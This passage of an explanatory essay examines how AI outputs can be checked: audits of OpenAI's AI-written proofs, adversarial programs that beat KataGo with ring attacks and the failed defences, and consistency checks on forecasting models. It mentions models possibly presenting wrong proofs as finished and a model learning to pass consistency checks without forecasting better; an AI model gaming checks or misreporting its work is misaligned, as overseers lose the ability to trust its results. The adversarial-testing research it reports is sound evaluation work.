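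Under that bound, about 35 of the 722 manuscripts could still be faulty. If the auditors found one faulty paper in the 60, the bound would rise to 7.7%, and if they found three, to 12.4%. By the same formula, lowering the bound to 1% would require them to check about 300 papers, a large part of the release, and find no faulty ones. Even auditing 60 papers would take 180 reports with three referees per paper, as in First Proof.

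The arithmetic assumes that the auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only 70% of the faulty papers, the bound from a clean sample of 60 rises to 7%. They would also have to check what the papers borrow from each other. The two manuscripts that borrowed the faulty construction may have contained no errors of their own, and a referee who trusted the construction would have passed them.

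Even a good audit only estimates how common errors are across the whole collection. If 3% of the manuscripts are wrong, the result on the Riemann zeta function doesn't necessarily have a 97% chance of being right, because errors may be more common in proofs of harder problems. OpenAI also didn't follow its standard procedure for that result, and people edited its text for readability. Anyone who wants to rely on it needs to have its proof checked.

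The first day's corrections cannot replace an audit. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure treats unread papers as correct. If readers had carefully checked only 100 manuscripts by then, the correction rate among them would have been 17%. Readers also choose papers on famous problems or in their own fields, as Buzzard did, so the papers they check are not a random sample. On the other hand, some of the 17 needed only a clearer hypothesis or a newer citation, and the three withdrawals all came from one mistake. The true rate of serious errors could therefore be higher or lower than 2.4%. Andrew Sutherland, who would later check the full Riemann proof, expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

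The formalised results are not a random sample either. Lean proofs are easier to write in areas where Mathlib already has the definitions, and a false theorem cannot have a Lean proof unless somebody exploits a bug. The errors are therefore concentrated among the results without Lean proofs. Suppose 36 of the 722 main results, or 5%, are wrong and 300 correct ones have Lean proofs. All 36 errors are then among the other 422, where the error rate is 8.5%. Auditors would learn most by drawing their 60 papers from that group.

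A few of the formalised manuscripts may still be worth reading, because a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, not that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the written proof, which could contain an error.

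### The problems that OpenAI did not report

The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only what it considered significant, so this is not the model's success rate. It has also released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times. Sutherland wants it to publish those problems too, and told Scientific American that this is how open science works.

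The failures would also help people judge the published proofs. If the model wrote a finished-looking but wrong proof for 3,600 of the problems, OpenAI would have had to catch nearly all of those proofs before publishing. If it missed one in 100, 36 of the 372 published families would be wrong, or almost 10%. If it missed one in 1,000, about four would be wrong, or 1%. But if the model usually admitted that it had no solution, even careless screening would have let few wrong proofs through. Readers who see only the published papers cannot tell which happened.

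There is some reason to worry about wrong proofs that look finished. Zvi quotes a prompt with the instruction that, even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Such a prompt may produce more ambitious attempts, but it does not encourage the model to report failure.

The choice of problems can also give a misleading impression of what the model can do. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed the questions itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's query about this. A model that chooses its own questions can choose ones it is able to answer. That would not make the theorems any less true, but it would make them weaker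 evidence of how the model performs on problems set by others.

OpenAI had given a fuller account of an earlier test. In February 2026 it published its attempts on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, which outside experts had set (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). OpenAI said that at least five attempts were likely correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but readers could see that the model often failed and that OpenAI's confidence was not always justified. That summer, OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Readers could not tell from this release how often the model had failed or whether OpenAI's confidence was justified. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many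 other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

### Publishing before verifying

In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not name them. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to discussions about how to inform the field. Critics complained that they could not verify the claims without proofs. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's website states that its nine members take no payment and have no power over any company.

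AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then sets out what they should do with the results if they continue. OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of this advice.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
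|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model and intends to continue such tests |
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is considering community-hosted ones |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Did not name the model or publish a full set of prompts, but gave ten reasoning summaries and estimates of computing |
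| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of the others | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of main results and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how the lab chose them | Gave the number of problems attempted, but no data on which ones failed |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, through existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

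OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics and that testing its internal models helps it develop tools for scientists. It describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Publishing them quickly could keep mathematicians from spending months on a problem that has already been solved privately, and AGMAI itself wants significant results released as soon as possible.

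Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. That seems right, and it need not have delayed the others. OpenAI could have presented the verified results as theorems and released the rest on the same day as unchecked drafts. Instead, it mixed the two in one collection, and the sign error turned up a day later.

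Others object to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics, in a statement of 7 October, pointed out that nobody in mathematics had asked for this work and OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central request. AHM (2026) called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. An earlier open letter from 28 Fields medallists, since signed by more than 8,000 colleagues, warned that using open problems to test models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. These objections would stand even if all 722 manuscripts were correct. Lee's complaint concerns verification more directly. She asks who should do the work of making sense of the texts. For now, readers do most of it. Human referees can take years to check a long technical paper, while the model took about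 three hours to produce an average result.

Some mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the Riemann result would get an instant Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports.

OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Before publishing anything, it had five outside physicists check that the Lean statement matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. It was still private, so outsiders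 could run the Lean proof through a computer but could not read the written argument.

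## Go and chess programs stronger than any human judge

Lean can check every step of a proof, but no program can check most Go moves this way, because each move has too many possible continuations. Players can still finish the game and see who won.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, but experts had found errors in its play. Lee predicted that he would win in a landslide, but he lost 4–1.

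### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 at a point most professionals would not have considered. It looked like a mistake to commentators at first, but they later admired it. AlphaGo won the game, and according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move "upended centuries of traditional wisdom".

AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a search. The policy network, which had first learned to imitate strong human players, suggested moves. The value network estimated who would win from each position, and the search used both to explore what might follow. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search must have valued the move very highly to overcome such a low probability. A spectator who saw these numbers would have known that AlphaGo was not just copying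 people badly, but would not have known whether the search was right.

In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 was a wedge in the middle of the board, which the Chinese professional Gu Li called a "divine move". Google DeepMind gives the chance of it being played as 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played several very bad moves and eventually resigned. The commentator David Ormerod suspected that AlphaGo's search had missed the danger because it spends little time on moves that seem unpromising.

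A spectator who relied on AlphaGo's record would have been right to trust move 37 in the second game but wrong to trust move 79 in the fourth. AlphaGo had won all six of its formal games against professionals before the second game and all eight before the fourth, so its record was better when it made the mistake. Its own estimates were no more reliable. AlphaGo was confident from about the middle of the second game, when commentators could not tell who was ahead, and it won, but its confidence in the fourth game was misplaced.

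AlphaGo's developers built it to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20, so spectators who judged its moves by points could also mistake sensible moves for errors. Late in the second game, for example, commentators thought move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance.

Even AlphaGo's developers seemed unsure at first about an early move in the fifth game. Hassabis (2016), who runs DeepMind, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the move "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". He also said that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early in that game, which it went on to win.

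### What a win says about one move

A short calculation shows how little the final result says about a single move. Suppose a spectator thinks that a strange move is equally likely to be sound or a slip. The program wins 90% of its games after a sound move and 80% after a slip. If it wins, the probability that the move was sound rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

If it loses, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. A strong player can make many mistakes and still win, so a win is weak evidence that any one move was good.

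Lee's move 78, the "divine move", may have won only because AlphaGo answered it badly. In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said that the team had fixed the fault and that AlphaGo would now answer the move properly and keep its advantage. The move may still have been Lee's best chance.

Programs can test a single move by finishing the game many times from the same position, both with the move and without it. Telling a 90% chance of winning from an 80% chance takes about 200 games for each version. This is far better evidence than one result, but it still depends on the skill of the players finishing the games. If a move has a refutation that neither player can find, it will look sound no matter how many games they play.

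Exact calculation is sometimes possible near the end of a game. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes testing KataGo, a free Go program, on endgame puzzles that an exact solver had already solved perfectly, partly to see whether a longer search ever leads KataGo to a worse move. In chess, computers have worked out the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Judging earlier positions requires less direct methods, such as looking for evaluations that contradict each other, as Fluri and colleagues did.

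### Ratings in place of judgment

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that asking grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves would have worked as a measure of its strength for decades. It would have failed by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. A grandmaster who loses every game also cannot easily tell whether the program is slightly or vastly stronger. Programs therefore play each other, and the results determine their ratings.

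The usual system is Elo. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect to score 50%, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects to score 91%. After a game, A's rating changes by

*K*(*S* − *E*_A)

where *S* is A's actual score and *K* sets how far one result can move the rating. With *K* = 20, a player 400 points ahead gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

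The formula also works backwards, from results to a rating difference. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, played a recent KataGo network without search against an older one with search. The network without search won 27 of 3,200 games. The odds against it were 3,173 to 27, which gives a rating difference of

400 × log₁₀(3173/27) ≈ 828 points

Wang and colleagues report about 823. Nobody had to understand a single move to get this number.

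They then estimated KataGo's strength relative to people by linking several such measurements. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, so they assumed it was about 400 points stronger than the best human player. They measured or extrapolated the rating differences between ELF OpenGo and various versions of KataGo. This gave a rating of about 4,500 for a KataGo that examines a few hundred possibilities per move, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The rating formula predicts that KataGo would win about 98% of games against that player, although the estimate included no games between them. At least one step in the estimate, the assumed 400-point gap, is weak because a player who wins only 83% of the time could still win 20 games in a row without extraordinary luck.

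Testing programs against each other suits Go and chess because the rules decide who won, and applying the rules takes far less skill than playing well. Programs can play thousands of games under the same conditions using few resources. The test also gets harder as the opponents improve, unlike an exam, which can't distinguish between two systems that both get full marks.

Few other tasks have all these advantages. Manheim gives the example of a system that detects a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. Doctors would mark the answer wrong, and they would learn otherwise only if someone checked whether the patient later fell ill. People can apply the Elo formula to systems that don't play games, for instance by asking users to vote for the better of two chatbot answers. But then the users decide which answer wins, so the rating measures how well a chatbot's answers convince them, whether or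 not those answers are true.

### An opponent that looks for errors

A rating predicts results against the kind of opponents that produced it. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against an opponent trained only to beat it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had already used KataGo for years to analyse their games, but Wang's team knew of nobody who had previously exploited the faults it found.

The adversary, a second program, was trained by repeatedly playing fixed copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but it could not see or change the network's internal numbers. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

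The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules that the programs used. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the adversary captures it all at once. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often does not fall until one move before the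 capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Elo ratings make no sense for this adversary, which wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo but loses to amateurs. The ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which isn't true here. The adversary's win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and so at least 1,200 points above the best human, who would then be expected to win less than one game in 1,000 against it.

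People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading programs, so the fault was not limited to one network or one memorised sequence of moves.

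Ordinary testing could easily miss this weakness. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games against itself, but self-play gave it little incentive to build such rings and none to attack them. An audit of randomly chosen games would also reveal almost nothing about games in which the opponent chooses positions that KataGo misreads.

The fault matters little to someone using KataGo to review an ordinary game, where such rings rarely appear, but it matters much more if anyone gains from making the program fail.

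### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began to repair the fault in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way, and later increased the share. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version. But after more training against that version, the adversary won 47% of games, using a slightly different ring.

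Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network design that can more easily connect distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older design used local features to judge whether a group was safe, and so failed on large rings.

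All three defences failed. The table includes the earlier result for May 2023 and one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% |
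| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring, new adversary | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, same new adversary | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would then need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The other attacks all used rings. These differed in size and shape, but an amateur who has understood one ring can defend against the others. KataGo had trained on many examples without learning how to defend against rings in general.

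The defences made KataGo harder to beat. One adversary won 81% of games against the version from the nine rounds, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. The figures of 27% in December 2023 and 56% in May 2024 come from different adversaries, so the rise does not mean that KataGo got worse.

Attackers still have an advantage. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes few resources. But the adversary with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat, and an attacker needs to find only one fault that the defender hasn't fixed. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program has no faults, because the attacker may just not have searched for long enough. Three of the adversaries from the nine rounds did poorly against versions of KataGo that the final one went on to beat.

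KataGo's developers have since announced its first official support for transformers, in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The developers report that the new networks are stronger, but their announcements do not mention ring attacks. The switch alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, since the earlier transformer also lost to ring attacks. The new networks may still do better, because they differ from that program and KataGo had been trained on ring positions for years. This can only be settled by testing them against new adversaries. The ratings on KataGo's website do not measure resistance to such attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may also inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site.

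### Teaching as a test

If a program has knowledge that people lack, people may be able to learn it from the program. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself. *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. They called these patterns "concepts" and found chess positions that illustrated each one.

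Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people didn't have but can learn.

The result is encouraging, but only four grandmasters took part. If the lessons had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice with this type of puzzle might also have helped. A larger study could show AlphaZero's solutions to only half of the players and compare the two halves.

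Such puzzles are also imperfect evidence of competence because AlphaZero's own moves served as the correct answers. The grandmasters' scores therefore show how well they learned to predict AlphaZero. This rules out the possibility that its strange moves are random, since nobody could learn to predict random moves in new positions, but it does not rule out a consistent mistake. KataGo misjudged rings in a regular way, and a student who learned to judge them as KataGo does would score well on puzzles that used KataGo's answers. AlphaZero's wins are the reason to think it taught the grandmasters something true.

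A better test is whether the students win more games afterwards. Fan Hui said that losing to AlphaGo had made him a better player, and within five months his world ranking had reportedly risen from 633 to about 300. But this is one player, and a ranking can rise for many reasons. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match meant to show that people can learn to play better with the help of AI. Shin, the world's strongest professional, had two extra stones and more time, and won two of the three games. We don't know how he would have done without years of studying with AI, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from that study.

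Pelrine's lessons from the adversary had a much clearer effect, because he started beating programs that no human could normally beat. Yet the adversary itself lost to amateurs, and what he learned from it worked only against opponents with the same fault. Students' wins therefore show that a lesson works against the opponents they beat, but they don't show that the teacher is good at the game.

A program's failure to teach people is even weaker evidence about the quality of its moves. Computers have worked out perfect chess endgames, some of them hundreds of moves long. The moves are correct, even though grandmasters cannot explain many of them.

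## Forecasts judged before the event

Someone who asks an AI system whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 must wait years to find out, and may have to act on the forecast long before then. A single probability gives the judge nothing to check in the meantime. But if a system makes several forecasts that contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. Testing for such contradictions is called a consistency check, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

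### Four rules and a certain profit

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts against four rules:

- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question must have the same answer.
- **Monotonicity over time:** some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall between 2035 and 2040, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower.
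- **Conditional probability:** the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* must equal the probability of *B* times the probability of *A* given *B*, because both are the probability that *A* and *B* happen together.

Forecasts can contradict each other even when each looks sensible alone. Suppose a system gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, and an 80% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency. The chance of winning both is then 40%. But the system also gives the party a 40% chance of winning the popular vote, and a 90% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. Those two forecasts put the chance of winning both at 36%.

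Betting shows why contradictory forecasts are a mistake. Suppose a system gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and will buy contracts at those prices that pay $1 if the statement comes true. A trader sells the system both contracts for $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. Exactly one statement will come true, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens. The trader can make this profit without knowing anything about the event, so the profit doesn't reveal which forecast is wrong.

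### Chess engines, language models and bail

Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing to check programs. The tester finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the program's answers break that relation. Fluri and colleagues proposed this as a general method for testing AI systems whose answers people cannot check. The tester has to understand the relation but doesn't have to be able to do the task.

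The first experiment used Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The researchers compared its scores for positions that even an amateur can see are equivalent. For example, rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win, and neither does playing the only legal move. The score should also barely change after the engine's own recommended move.

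| Check | Positions | Scores differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' pieces swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Eight times as much search made contradictions after recommended moves only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Random sampling was inefficient for finding the worst contradictions. When tested on a stronger setting of Leela, a program that kept altering and recombining the most contradictory boards found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with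 0.05% for random boards.

KataGo would presumably have failed the recommended-move check just before it lost a ring of stones, but a tester would first have had to reach such a position.

In the second experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are long out of date. The table shows how often the models badly broke each rule. The last column gives the results after the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering.

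| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probability | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For negation and paraphrase, a discrepancy above 0.2 counted as a bad violation. For conditional probability, the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy first, so anything above 0.04 counted. The gap between 40% and 36% in the election example is right at that limit. This stricter test partly explains the high failure rates in the last row.

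Some contradictions came from misreading the question. GPT-3.5-turbo often overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event. Randomness explained only a small part of the contradictions. Asking the model the same question four times in identical words produced serious violations in 6% of cases, compared with 31% when the wording varied. The instruction to consider the opposite question made GPT-4 more consistent on negation but not on the other rules.

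In the third experiment, on legal decisions, the researchers took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten altered versions of each, five with a more serious record and five with a less serious one. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release each suspect on bail. A suspect should not be better off for having committed more crimes, though this rule is moral rather than logical. The model's answers broke the rule in 78 cases, or 5%. Most of these involved an answer of "undecided", and only 10 were switches between yes and no.

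A related test used a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording one random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Targeted tests also found many more faults than random ones in chess.

Whether to rely on an inconsistent system depends on how large its contradictions are and what the alternative is. The chess engine Leela, for example, contradicts itself and still beats every human player. Fluri and colleagues conclude that contradictions make a model's forecasts inherently unreliable, which is too strong if it means that nobody should use them.

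### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

The usual measure of a forecast once the outcome is known is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

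Consistency checks would be more useful if they predicted this score in advance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether they do. They first needed a common unit for different kinds of contradiction, and chose the profit that a trader could guarantee. In their version, prices move as the trader trades, so the profit is smaller than in the example with fixed prices. If *p* is the probability of the event and *q* that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

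−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

If a forecaster gives an event a 0.6 chance of happening and a 0.5 chance of not happening, a trader can push the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, and earn about 0.01 whatever happens. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the trader earns about 0.057. This contradiction is worse because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts it at 1%.

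The researchers tested eight language models on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers used these questions to build thousands of sets of logically related questions covering ten rules, then measured the contradictions in the models' forecasts and compared them with the models' Brier scores. In the table, 1 would mean that accuracy rose in exact proportion to consistency, and 0 would mean that there was no such relation.

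| Rule | Correlation with accuracy, forecasting sites | Correlation with accuracy, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues write that their measures correlate positively with accuracy, which is true of the combined scores but not of every rule. On the news questions, models that did better on the negation rule tended to forecast slightly worse.

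Part of the relation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks, as the paper acknowledges. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures. The researchers also tested few models and left out those that forecast worse than guessing. The conditional check looks promising, but there is little evidence that it would distinguish between two equally capable systems.

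Inconsistency was still common. On over half of the negation pairs, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, contradicted itself at least as badly as if it had given an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but sometimes still misapply probability.

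### Removing the contradictions

If inaccurate forecasters contradict themselves more, removing the contradictions might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini a question and a logically related one, then replaced the model's answers with the consistent ones that the trader would have reached. For example, forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation would become about 0.55 and 0.45. Repeating the procedure up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

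A calculation suggests why. If the event happens, the original pair has an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.25)/2 = 0.205, and the repaired pair scores 0.2025. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.305 and 0.3025. The repair improves the average by only 0.0025 in either case. Most of the error comes from not knowing whether the event will happen, and comparing the two forecasts adds no information about that.

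A consistent forecaster can also be less accurate than an inconsistent one. Suppose a second system gives the event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1. It passes the negation test, but if the event doesn't happen, each forecast scores 0.81, far worse than the contradictory pair.

A perfect forecaster would pass every consistency test, but passing doesn't show that a forecaster is good. Someone who always answers 0.5 satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation. This forecaster fails the conditional probability rule, because the probability of A and B should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, which here is 0.25 rather than 0.5. A bail model that refuses everyone would likewise pass a test for whether it ever favours a suspect with a worse record.

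More consistency rules would not catch every bad forecaster. A forecaster who is certain that a war will start next month, and correctly derives every other forecast from that belief, may never contradict himself. Developers who reward a model for consistency may get a system like this.

Fluri and colleagues write that contradictions may exist even when none are found, and that people should not fully trust a future model just because it passes simple checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. They expect this to be difficult if there are many different checks, because passing them all probably requires a coherent picture of the world. They suggest choosing the checks at random or having a second AI system look for ones the model is likely to fail. Both would make the checks harder to game, but a model with a coherent picture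 of the world could still be wrong.

### Waiting for the answers

In forecasting tournaments, AI systems predict events that have not happened yet and are scored once the outcomes are known. Metaculus (2026) points out that developers cannot train a system on answers that do not exist. A long record of forecasts can also show how well calibrated a system is, for example whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

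AI systems improved quickly by this measure. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, did better, at 0.081. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with news searches.

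"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data could not show a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline was not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

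Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. After correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten it by more than chance could explain. A program that just repeated the price would therefore have beaten most of them, and a good score on these questions may be due more to the market than to the system.

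Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which teams of professional forecasters and teams of AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026) reports the results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
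| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

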